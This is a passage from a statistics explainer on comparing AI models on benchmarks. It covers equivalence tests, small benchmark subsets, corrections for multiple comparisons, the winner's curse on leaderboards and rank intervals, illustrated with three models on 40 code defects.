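An equivalence test makes this a formal claim. The researcher states a margin in advance, such as one point, and the null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large in either direction. Donald Schuirmann showed in 1987 that the researcher can reject this hypothesis at the 0.05 level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level. With a one-point margin, the MMLU-Pro pair passes and the Winogrande pair does not.

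Small sets of defects are rarely enough to pass such a test. On 40 defects with a 6–5 split, the Bonett–Price method gives a 90% interval of about −12 to 17 points. A benchmark needs about 1,200 defects to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points when two models are truly equal and disagree on 35% of defects. When a paper describes two models as "comparable" based on 40 defects, the results usually show only that the test did not detect a difference.

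The margin is a judgement about how large a gap matters. Almost any two models would count as equivalent under a wide enough margin, so the researcher has to state it before seeing the results.

### Can a smaller, carefully chosen set do the same work?

Running a coding agent on more than a thousand defects is expensive, so developers have looked for small subsets that can stand in for large benchmarks. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, chose 100 questions to represent the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They used item response theory, which comes from educational testing and models the chance of a right answer as

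Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α·θ))

Here θ describes the model's abilities, α describes which abilities the question requires and β is the question's difficulty. They fitted α and β to the results of models already tested on the full benchmark, grouped similar questions and took one from each of 100 groups. A new model answers only those 100 questions, and the formula helps predict its score on the rest.

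The predictions were within about two points of the full score on average. A random sample of 100 questions has an average error of nearly four points for a model that scores around 50%, so the method is a good way to get a rough score with little testing. But an error of two points in each score can reverse the order of two models a point apart.

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested several ways of choosing a subset of a benchmark. For each, they found the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which the subset puts the better model ahead at least 80% of the time. This standard is easier to meet than 80% power, since the lead on the subset doesn't have to be statistically significant. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, the best method could meet it for models more than four points apart, but for models two points apart, no method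 ranked more than 65% of pairs correctly. Separating models with similar scores often took 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as the specialised methods. Among models with about 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were too close for a 25-question subset to rank reliably.

The methods also rely on new models behaving like old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 of these methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing at most 50 items. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, taking a random sample of items and applying a regression fitted to the earlier models' results cut the average error by 37% compared with simply averaging the sample. When the new models were stronger than the earlier ones, none of the established methods consistently beat the simple average. A method that Zhang and colleagues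 adapted from other areas of statistics did, but its gains were modest.

Polo and colleagues found that their predictions held up well on newer models. Zhang and colleagues ran a harsher test by deliberately using the best models as the new ones. Their test is also closer to how developers use a leaderboard, where the most important comparison is usually between the strongest models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports even less favorable results. It tested two ways of choosing informative items, and neither reliably beat random selection at recovering the full ranking, at any subset size.

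If a subset of 50 defects exactly predicted every model's score on the full benchmark of 500, a comparison based on the subset would still have the item-sampling noise of 500 defects. A well-chosen subset can save money on running the models, but detecting a gap too small for the full benchmark to detect requires new defects.

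## What changes when many models are compared at once?

A leaderboard rarely compares only two models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a reader who scans the table can pick out any of them. Suppose all ten are equally good. Each test at the 0.05 level then has a 5% chance of a false positive, and 45 independent tests would produce at least one with probability

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ = 90%

The pairwise tests on a real leaderboard of ten models aren't independent, because each model takes part in nine of them and they all use the same defects. If the defects happen to suit one model, it looks too strong against several rivals at once, so false positives tend to cluster. If the ten models are equally good and their results all overlap to the same degree, the normal approximation puts the chance of at least one false positive at about 63%. The average number of false positives is 45 × 0.05, or 2.25, whether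 or not the tests are independent.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six pairwise tests gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, nearly four times the intended 5%. The rate would have been 26% if the tests had been independent, but correlation between them lowered it.

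### The Bonferroni bound

The set of comparisons that a researcher treats together is called a family, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep this rate at or below a chosen level α, usually 0.05. It tests each of the m comparisons at the level α/m.

The proof takes one line. Suppose that m₀ of the m comparisons are between equally good models. A false positive can come only from these m₀, and each produces one with probability at most α/m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

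Pr(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

The argument works for any m₀, so the guarantee holds even if some of the models really do differ. It also holds however the tests are related, because dependence can only make the true error rate lower than the bound. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) are therefore mistaken when they describe the correction as implicitly assuming independence in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the Bonferroni correction brought the error rate down to 4.2%.

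If the tests really are independent, the chance of no false positive among m equal pairs is (1 − level)ᵐ. Setting this to 1 − α gives the Šidák correction:

level for each test = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

For 45 comparisons the level is 0.00114, against 0.00111 for Bonferroni. The choice between these two corrections almost never affects a result.

### Holm's procedure

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be once some of the differences are clearly real. Sture Holm's 1979 procedure relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and neither that comparison nor any later one counts as significant.

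Holm's procedure keeps the error rate at or below α. Before its first false positive, it has declared only real differences, so all m₀ of the equal pairs remain and the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ p-values for these pairs to fall below α/m₀, which by the Bonferroni argument has a probability of at most α.

Holm's correction finds every result significant that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, with the same limit on the chance of any false positive, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests seven rules for use in language model evaluation, and the largest p-value was 0.0397. Holm's threshold for that p-value was 0.05 because the other six had already passed, so it passed too. It failed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

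### A third model on the 40 defects

Let a third model, C, attempt the same 40 defects as A and B. It fixes 15 of them, a repair rate of 37.5%. The discordant defects split 12 to 1 between A and C, and 7 to 4 between B and C. With three models there are three comparisons:

| Pair | Split | Mid-p | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p | Gap (points) | Bonferroni-adjusted interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
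| A and C | 12–1 | 0.0018 | 0.017 | 0.0055 | 27.5 | 9 to 46 |
| A and B | 11–3 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 20 | −1 to 41 |
| B and C | 7–4 | 0.39 | not reached | 0.39 | 7.5 | −12 to 27 |

A's lead over C easily meets its threshold. A's lead over B has a mid-p value of 0.035, which was significant when A and B were the only models. The threshold for this comparison is now 0.025, so Holm's procedure stops here and the lead is no longer significant. Adjusted p-values give the same result but can be compared directly with 0.05. They are the original values, ordered from smallest to largest and multiplied by 3, 2 and 1, except that an adjusted value can never be smaller than the one before it.

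The intervals use the Bonferroni level of 0.05/3 for each gap, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. The interval for A's lead over B, previously 2.7 to 37.3 points, becomes 20 ± 2.39 × 8.8, or about −1 to 41 points. All three intervals will contain their true gaps at least 95% of the time, to the extent that the normal approximation is reliable with 40 defects. The Bonett–Price method gives a slightly wider interval for A's lead over B, from −3 to 41 points.

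In 1986 Juliet Shaffer pointed out that null hypotheses about pairs are logically connected. Once A and C have been found to differ, B can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses is true. Shaffer's procedure therefore compares the next p-value with 0.05 instead of Holm's 0.025, which makes A's lead over B significant again, and it gives the same protection as Holm. But the exact p-value for A and B is 0.057, which isn't significant even without a correction. Whether A's lead is significant thus depends on both the version of McNemar's test and the correction, and a researcher who announced Holm in advance can't switch to Shaffer after seeing the table.

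Mandujano Reyes reports a similarly close case from real results. Six open models scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. In an alternative analysis that modelled the questions and subjects explicitly, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

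### Allowing a share of false positives

With hundreds of comparisons, a researcher may accept a few false positives as long as most of the declared differences are real. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a different target for this purpose in 1995, the false discovery rate. It is the average, over repeated experiments, of

number of false positives / number of differences declared

with the fraction counted as zero when the researcher declares nothing. If all the models are equal, any declared difference is false and the fraction is 1, so the false discovery rate is then the same as the family-wise error rate. It is more lenient only when there are real differences to find.

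Their procedure again sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the last position k at which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × α/m

and declares the k smallest significant, including any that missed their own threshold along the way. For A and B the threshold is 2 × 0.05/3, or 0.033, which 0.035 narrowly misses. In larger families the contrast with Holm is much greater. The thirtieth of 45 p-values has to be below 0.033 under Benjamini–Hochberg and below 0.0031 under Holm. The original proof covered independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependence but not to all.

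Gelman and colleagues compare the methods using a trial of a programme for premature and underweight infants at eight sites. The programme had a significant effect at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to comparisons of nine models on about 160 accounting tasks. Of the 36 gaps between pairs of models, 34 remained significant. The other two, of 1.2 and 1.9 points, were between neighbours in the ranking. This is strong evidence that the ranking is broadly right, but a false discovery rate of 5% is compatible with one or two errors among the 34 significant gaps. Those errors would most likely be among the closest pairs, which readers care about most. A leaderboard meant to support every pairwise claim should control the family-wise error rate instead.

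### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible relationship between the tests. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's method of 2005 estimates the actual relationship by resampling, in these steps:

1. For each pair of models, divide the observed gap by its standard error, ignoring the sign.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample of the defects, keeping every model's result attached to each defect.
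3. For each pair, calculate how many standard errors the resampled gap lies from the observed gap. Record only the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded distances is the cut-off.
5. Declare every pair whose value from the first step is above the cut-off.
6. Remove those pairs, find a new and lower cut-off for the pairs that remain, and continue until no further pair passes.

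The distances between the resampled gaps and the observed gap show how much a gap varies by chance alone. A false positive occurs somewhere in the set of comparisons only if the largest observed gap between equally good models exceeds the cut-off, which happens about 5% of the time. If two comparisons nearly always go wrong together, the largest distance is about the same with both as with one, so including the second barely raises the cut-off.

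Allowing for the correlation between comparisons lowers the cut-off only slightly on a leaderboard where all models overlap to a similar degree. For ten such models, the required gap falls from 3.26 standard errors under Bonferroni to about 3.16. The reduction is larger when the family contains near-duplicates, such as several slightly different versions of one model that are each compared with the same other models.

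*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated 48 strongly correlated ways of analysing the same medical question when there was no real effect. With 100 patients, at least one analysis gave a false positive in about 70% of simulated data sets, compared with 91% for 48 independent tests. The minP adjustment, a resampling method based on the smallest p-value, held the chance of at least one false positive at 5%. The Bonferroni correction pushed it below 5%, which reduced power somewhat.

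### How many discordant defects a correction requires

Corrections are harder to satisfy on small benchmarks because an exact test can't produce an arbitrarily small p-value. If n discordant defects all favour the same model, the exact McNemar p-value is 2/2ⁿ. Under a Bonferroni correction for m comparisons, significance therefore requires

2/2ⁿ ≤ 0.05/m

If the weaker model never wins a defect, six discordant defects are enough for a significant result in a single comparison. Ten comparisons require nine each, and 45 require eleven each. The requirement increases by about one each time the number of comparisons doubles. For cases where the weaker model does win some defects, the table shows the least uneven split that is still significant.

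| Comparisons in the family | Weaker model wins none | Wins one | Wins three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–0 | 8–1 | 12–3 |
| 3 (three models) | 7–0 | 10–1 | 14–3 |
| 10 (five models) | 9–0 | 12–1 | 16–3 |
| 45 (ten models) | 11–0 | 14–1 | 19–3 |

Model A found 11 defects that B missed, and missed three that B found. In a comparison of ten models, A would have to find 19 that B missed, with the same three losses, for the difference to be significant. That is a lead of 40 percentage points on 40 defects. These thresholds apply to the smallest p-value in the family. Holm's method relaxes them for later comparisons, but it stops if no comparison passes the first threshold. The mid-p version requires one defect fewer in the first column.

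*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 models by the speed and efficiency of the code they write, tests all 78 pairs with Holm's procedure. One of its competitions has only ten problems, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves the tests little power. Even if one model beat another on all ten problems, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.002, which is above the first Holm threshold of 0.0006 for 78 comparisons.

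Medical trials with few participants and many outcomes have the same limit. *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing* shows that a crossover experiment on N people, with a coin toss deciding each person's order of treatments, can't give an exact p-value below 1/2ᴺ, however strong the effect.

### Corrected bootstrap intervals

A Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons moves the lower end of the interval from the 2.5th percentile of the resampled gaps to the 0.056th. With 10,000 resamples, only five or six fall below that point, so the endpoint depends on very few random draws. Hesterberg's standard requires about 15,000 resamples for one comparison, 46,000 for three, 150,000 for ten and 690,000 for 45. Running that many is still feasible on a small benchmark, but few analysts would do so if they used a program's default setting.

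Simulated p-values have a related limit. As Chandrahas notes, they cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random draws and the observed result counts as one more. With 1,000 draws, no result can pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 50 comparisons at the 0.05 level, however large the gap between models.

The bootstrap overstates the significance of lopsided results. Taking more resamples doesn't fix this, and correcting for multiple comparisons makes it worse. Suppose A and another model differ on seven of 40 defects and A wins all seven. The share of resamples that leave out all seven is (33/40)⁴⁰, or 0.046%. That is less than the 0.056% that an interval corrected for 45 comparisons excludes at each end, so even the corrected interval lies entirely above zero. The exact p-value is 0.016, well over the corrected threshold of 0.0011. With no losses, A would need 11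 wins to meet that threshold.

### The cost in benchmark size

To keep 80% power after a correction, the benchmark has to be larger. In the sample-size formula, the stricter level replaces 1.96 by a bigger number. Kotawala's 40 comparisons between open models raise it to 3.23, and the required number of items grows by a factor of

(3.23 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.11

The Šidák factor is 2.10, and the Holm correction is never stricter than Bonferroni. The number of unresolved pairs rises from 11 to 14 of 40. Of the three additional pairs, two have gaps between two and five points and one has a gap above five. All the findings for gaps above five points held under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

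Correcting for 45 comparisons multiplies the number of defects needed by only 2.14, and correcting for 1,000 would multiply it by about 3.1. Detecting a 20-point gap with A and B's level of disagreement takes 61 defects for a single comparison, 81 for three models and 130 for ten. Correction therefore substantially reduces the statistical power of a benchmark with 40 defects and no way to get more. On a benchmark with thousands of items, most gaps worth discussing remain significant after correction. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found the same four of nine neighbouring pairs unresolved with or without correction.

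### Simulations of Holm, Shaffer and Romano–Wolf

Arawjo compared these methods in artificial families of 3, 5, 10 and 20 models, with 15 to 1,000 items, and then in families of 3 or 5 real models, with samples of 10 to 100 items. Power here means the share of simulations in which a method separated the best model from every other model, a demanding standard. The figures are for pass/fail scores and are averaged over all sample sizes.

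| Method | False positives, artificial data | Power, artificial data | False positives, real data | Power, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

Holm, Shaffer and Bonferroni were very conservative in the smallest sets, where mid-p values change in large steps. With 15 artificial items, they produced at least one false positive in only 0.2% of families of comparisons, against an intended 5%. That rate rose to 1.0% with 30 items and 2.6% with 100. Romano–Wolf came closer to 5%, but reached 7.8% on real data with ten items. It is less reliable when a small set has very lopsided pass/fail results, because they leave little variation to resample.

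Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer than 30 or when any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. This advice seems reasonable for graded scores. For pass/fail results, the case for Romano–Wolf is weak, since it had the same power as Shaffer's procedure on artificial data and slightly less on real data, with more false positives on both. Shaffer's procedure can also be applied directly to McNemar p-values that a paper has already reported. A code-repair study with tens of defects can therefore use Shaffer's procedure by default without losing power.

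Arawjo recommends computing intervals with the Bonett–Price formula at the Šidák level. On artificial pass/fail data, all the intervals in a family contained their true gaps 98% of the time. With 15 items, a bootstrap method that uses the correlation achieved this only 78% of the time.

### Choosing the family

All of these methods require the researcher to decide which comparisons belong in the same family. This decision matters most when the family could be large. Arawjo gives the example of eight models tested with five prompts each. The 40 combinations form 780 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a 15–0 split for significance.

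A narrower question justifies a smaller family of comparisons. If a paper is meant to show only that a new model beats nine existing ones, there are nine comparisons instead of 45, and a 9–0 split is enough. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) declared a primary family of ten comparisons, between its own model and ten others on one type of task. All ten remained significant after Holm's procedure. The paper reported its other comparisons as secondary, with uncorrected intervals, which is fair as long as nobody later presents one of them as a main result.

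The family, meaning the set of comparisons that a correction covers, must not depend on the results. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compared seven adapted versions of a model with one another and with the original. It corrected for all 28 pairs, even where it reported only the seven comparisons with the original, so that the family would stay the same size whichever systems scored highest. A researcher who picks the most striking pair from a leaderboard has in effect searched all the pairs, so the correction should cover all of them.

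The right correction is less obvious when the claims are about neighbours in the ranking. Kotawala compares ten models and declares two families of comparisons before looking at the p-values, one with the nine pairs of neighbours and the other with all 45 pairs. Which models are neighbours still depends on the results, but ranking puts the models with the closest scores next to each other, so choosing neighbours favours unremarkable results over striking ones. Correcting for only the nine comparisons is defensible if the claims are confined to neighbours.

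Chandrahas takes the stricter view that comparisons a researcher performed but didn't report belong in the family too. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs of nine models using their published scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant on its own by the usual formula for independent scores. Chandrahas used an unpaired test because the results for each question weren't public. A paired test might well have found all three gaps significant.

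The size of the family made no difference in that example. The other 33 comparisons passed, so the remaining three p-values were tested against thresholds of 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05. The same three would have had the same thresholds in a family of only the eight neighbouring pairs. Under Holm, adding comparisons that are certain to pass has almost no effect on the others, so the family can be defined broadly with little loss of power when most of the gaps are large.

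Correcting for multiple comparisons within separate families of tests is less strict than correcting across all the tests at once. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit code, treats each outcome across its seven models as a separate family and lists the families. This is common practice, but each family has its own 5% error rate, so three independent families have a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

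### The case against correcting

Some researchers reject all corrections. In the best-known objection, *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for everything observed, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He added that protecting against false positives makes researchers miss more real effects. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, repeated both points and compared a corrected analysis to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some of the results are abnormal.

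Frane (2020) is clearly right to reply, in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, that the claim about the universal null hypothesis is false. The Bonferroni proof holds however many of the null hypotheses are false, and two true ones are enough to nearly double the error rate. Perneger's analogy describes an omnibus test, a single test of whether all the models are equal. Mandujano Reyes ran one on the six MMLU-Pro models and got a p-value of 0.0005, which shows that they aren't all equal but not which ones differ. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections identified three specific pairs that differ.

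Correcting for multiple comparisons does reduce statistical power, and Frane recommends collecting a larger sample or withholding the claim until someone does. That is harder in code repair, where defects are scarce. But omitting the correction adds no information about the models. It only means that more differences are declared significant, and on a small benchmark many of the added ones will be exaggerated or wrong.

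Perneger's strongest point is that the meaning of a finding shouldn't depend on how many other tests someone ran. The example with model C illustrates the problem, because A's lead over B stopped being significant when C was added, even though A's and B's results on all 40 defects stayed the same. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the difficulty to a conflict between local evidence and global error rates. It discusses a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and a newspaper reports the one colour that reaches significance. A p-value of 0.003 for that colour would be fairly encouraging on its own, but it fails a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

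The conflict mostly disappears once the purposes of the split and the correction are separated. The 11–3 split measures the evidence about A and B, and C has no bearing on it. The correction controls how often a procedure declares a false winner, which depends on how many comparisons it makes. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) goes further and calls it a fallacy to use family-based error rates for conclusions about individual hypotheses. Someone who decided before the test to choose between A and B, and doesn't care about C, can ignore the correction, but most leaderboard readers didn't choose their pair in advance and focus on whatever stands out.

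Critics also complain that the choice of family is arbitrary, since a family could in principle include every test in a researcher's career. Frane answers that the choice is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of a significance level or a sample size. Treating each test separately is itself an extreme choice of family. Frane finds no scientific basis for the common belief that tests planned in advance are exempt from correction. Planning fixes the number of tests, which makes a correction possible, but each planned test still adds a chance of error.

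Gelman and colleagues object for a different reason. They doubt that two effects are ever exactly equal, so they see little value in controlling how often a test rejects equality. They worry more about getting the sign of a difference wrong or exaggerating its size. But those errors also add up across comparisons. If ten models are nearly equal, uncorrected pairwise tests will still find about two significant differences on average, and nearly half of those will favor the weaker model.

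They propose a multilevel model, which treats the true repair rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread. Each language model's estimated rate moves towards the overall average, and it moves further when the scores are noisy or when the observed spread is hardly wider than chance would produce. This adjustment is called partial pooling. A correction for multiple comparisons would leave A's lead over B at 20 points and widen the interval. Partial pooling would reduce the lead to about 17 points, by a rough calculation from the three models' results, because only about five sixths of the observed variation between the models seems to be real. If the models had differed by no more than chance predicts, the estimated gaps between them would have shrunk almost to zero.

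This approach addresses exaggerated gaps, which corrections for multiple comparisons do not, and is probably the better way to estimate how far apart the models on a large leaderboard are. It assumes that the models are comparable enough to share a distribution. That is plausible for 20 models of similar size, but less so for a list that mixes the strongest commercial systems with small open ones. Three models are also too few to estimate a spread reliably. For a paper with a handful of models and tens of defects, the Holm or Shaffer correction requires fewer assumptions.

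Perneger advised describing which tests were performed and why, which is worth doing alongside any correction. If a leaderboard publishes the discordant counts for all 45 pairs, readers can calculate the uncorrected p-value for a single pair they have in mind, or apply Holm's correction to all 45 p-values if they want to search the whole table.

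## Is the top-ranked model really the best?

Correcting for multiple comparisons limits the false differences that a reader finds in a leaderboard, but the top model's score is still too high on average. The model ranks first because of its high score, which usually reflects luck as well as ability. This bias is called the winner's curse.

### How much of the winning score is luck

Suppose ten models all have a true repair rate of 50%, and each attempts 40 defects. The standard error of each score is 7.9 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the largest one averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, which is the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution:

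expected overstatement = 1.54 × 7.9 = 12 points

The leader will therefore score about 62% on average, although it is no better than the other nine. The nominal 95% interval (±1.96) lies entirely above the true rate of 50% for any model that fixes at least 26 of the 40 defects, and the leader of ten equal models does so about 34% of the time. The Wilson interval misses the true rate 18% of the time. Both intervals miss too often here because they assume that the reader chose the model before seeing the scores.

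Testing the models on the same defects reduces the overstatement, because only the errors that the models don't share affect which model ranks first. If every pair of models' results has the same correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For A and B, ρ is 0.35, which would reduce the 12 points to about 10. Ten versions of one model that agree on 90% of defects would have a ρ of 0.8 and an overstatement of about 5 points.

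| Equally good models | 40 defects, independent errors | 40 defects, ρ = 0.35 | 500 defects, ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 12.2 points | 9.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 17.8 points | 14.3 points | 4.1 points |

Real models are rarely exactly equal, and the overstatement shrinks as their true success rates move apart. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) found this pattern in simulations of choices between uncertain alternatives. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. When the true rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner scored 51.5% on average, but its true rate averaged 50.3%, and the weaker model won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the expected overstatement was less than 0.01 points.

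### Correcting the winning score

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new defects, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. When there are no new defects, a bootstrap can estimate how much the winner's score is overstated. Xu and colleagues resample the tasks, find the model that scores highest on the resample, and calculate how far that score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over thousands of resamples, adjust the average for the size of the resamples, and subtract it from the winning score.

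Xu and colleagues have to use resamples smaller than the benchmark. An ordinary bootstrap draws from the observed scores, so a model that leads by luck also tends to lead in the resamples, and the bootstrap underestimates the uncertainty about which model is best. Smaller resamples are noisier, which makes small leads matter less. Each resample has m = N^0.9 tasks, or 268 for a benchmark of N = 500. They then multiply the average excess by √(m/N) to return it to the scale of the full benchmark.

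The method was checked on 14 benchmarks by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picking a winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. On the full benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a set of 50 instruction-following tasks attempted by 81 models. The method can overcorrect when the winner is clear. In the example with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.18 points on average when almost no correction was needed.

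### Multiple comparisons with the best

A corrected score still doesn't show which model is best. Jason Hsu developed a method for this in the early 1980s, known as multiple comparisons with the best, or MCB. Hsu (1981), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"*, gave upper limits for how far each alternative is from the best, and Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, extended the method to two-sided intervals. For each model i, the quantity of interest is

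true rate of model i − highest true rate among the other models

The difference between model i's true score and the highest true score among the other models is positive only if model i is the single best. If the upper end of the confidence interval for this difference is below zero, the researcher rules model i out. The remaining models form a confidence set, which includes the truly best model at least 95% of the time.

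This takes less evidence than ranking every pair. The set is wrong only if it leaves out the best model, and that requires a rival to appear to beat that model by a wide enough margin. With ten models, nine comparisons matter instead of 45, and only errors in one direction count. If all ten overlap equally, a model drops out when a rival leads it by about 2.4 standard errors, whereas a test of all pairs requires about 3.2. Using the standard error of the gap between A and B, these margins are 21 and 28 points. Minitab's *What is Hsu's MCB?* also recommends the method for its tighter intervals.

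A paired-bootstrap version resembles the Romano–Wolf method, but it tests one candidate at a time and counts only the rivals' leads over it:

1. Take one model as the candidate for best. For each rival, calculate its lead over the candidate and the standard error of that lead. The lead is negative if the rival scored lower.
2. Draw 10,000 resamples of whole defects. In each one, calculate how many standard errors each rival's resampled lead is above its observed lead, and record the largest of these values.
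3. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.
4. Rule the candidate out if any rival's observed lead, divided by its standard error, exceeds the cut-off. Otherwise, keep it in the set.
5. Do the same with every other model as the candidate.

If the candidate is the best model, no rival has a true lead over it, so any observed lead above the cut-off must be due to chance. Such a lead appears at most about 5% of the time.

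For models A, B and C on the 40 defects, the normal approximation gives a cut-off for B of about 1.9 standard errors. A leads B by 2.3 standard errors and C by 3.5, so the 95% set contains only A. Holm's procedure gave a weaker result because it also allowed for errors in the other direction and for the comparison of B with C.

With so few discordant defects, however, the result still depends on the test. The researcher can replace the bootstrap with one-sided McNemar tests, each at level 0.05/2 = 0.025 because B has two rivals. For the 11–3 split, the mid-p value is 0.018, which rules B out, but the exact p-value is 0.029, which does not. A cautious report on 40 defects would therefore list both A and B as possibly the best.

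### How often the named winner is best

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, applied paired-bootstrap multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across repeated draws of test prompts, the model with the highest score was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The MCB sets of possible best models included the true best at least 95% of the time, but they were large, with 8 to 35 models.

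The figure of 0% to 58% is a harsh measure, because it counts a winner as a failure even if it falls only a tenth of a point short of the best model. When many models are close in quality, the top-ranked one can be excellent even if it is almost never the best. The size of the sets is more informative. A 95% set of 35 models means that the test items aren't enough to identify the best one, though the 35 may still differ in quality.

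Some leaderboards do have a secure top position. *MS MARCO* (2021) took two public leaderboards for search systems, one with 5,793 test queries, and resampled their results 1,000 times. The leading system on each never fell below third place, and the paper concluded that neither led by luck.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval shows how high or low in the table a model could belong, given the data. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), for example, reports the range of positions each system takes across bootstrap resamples, and describes the systems at the top of its leaderboard as indistinguishable.

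Bootstrap rank intervals are unreliable when models are tied. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. This happens because resampling treats accidental leads as real, which is also the problem with the winning score.

Neuhof and Benjamini instead build the interval by counting significant differences, a method that Holm proposed in 2013. With M models and rank 1 as the best,

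best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

worst possible rank = M − number of models significantly worse

Each model's rank interval comes from one-sided tests against all the other models, with Holm's correction applied at half the error rate for each end of the interval. In the simulations with ties, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time.

With mid-p values, the 95% rank intervals for the three models on 40 defects are 1 to 1 for A, 1 to 3 for B and 2 to 3 for C. A's interval allows only first place, yet B's also includes it, because the 95% guarantee covers each model separately. A's interval depends on its comparisons with B and C, and the clear win over C relaxes Holm's threshold for the comparison with B, which A's lead then passes. B's interval has no such clear result, so the same lead misses the stricter threshold. Neuhof and Benjamini warn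 that separate guarantees aren't enough for someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking. That reader needs intervals that are all correct together 95% of the time, or an MCB set.

Many leaderboards combine several tasks, and a model can rank high on one and low on another. The hierarchical method predicts a model's rank on a new task of the same kind. It first computes a rank interval for each existing task, then sorts the lower ends and the upper ends separately. With N tasks and a chosen error rate α, the prediction interval runs

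from the lower end in position ⌊(N + 1) × α/2⌋ to the upper end in position ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − α/2)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding down and up. If the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, its interval is equally likely to fall at any place in the sorted lists. The prediction interval therefore contains the new rank with a probability of at least 1 − α, minus the error rate of the task-level intervals.

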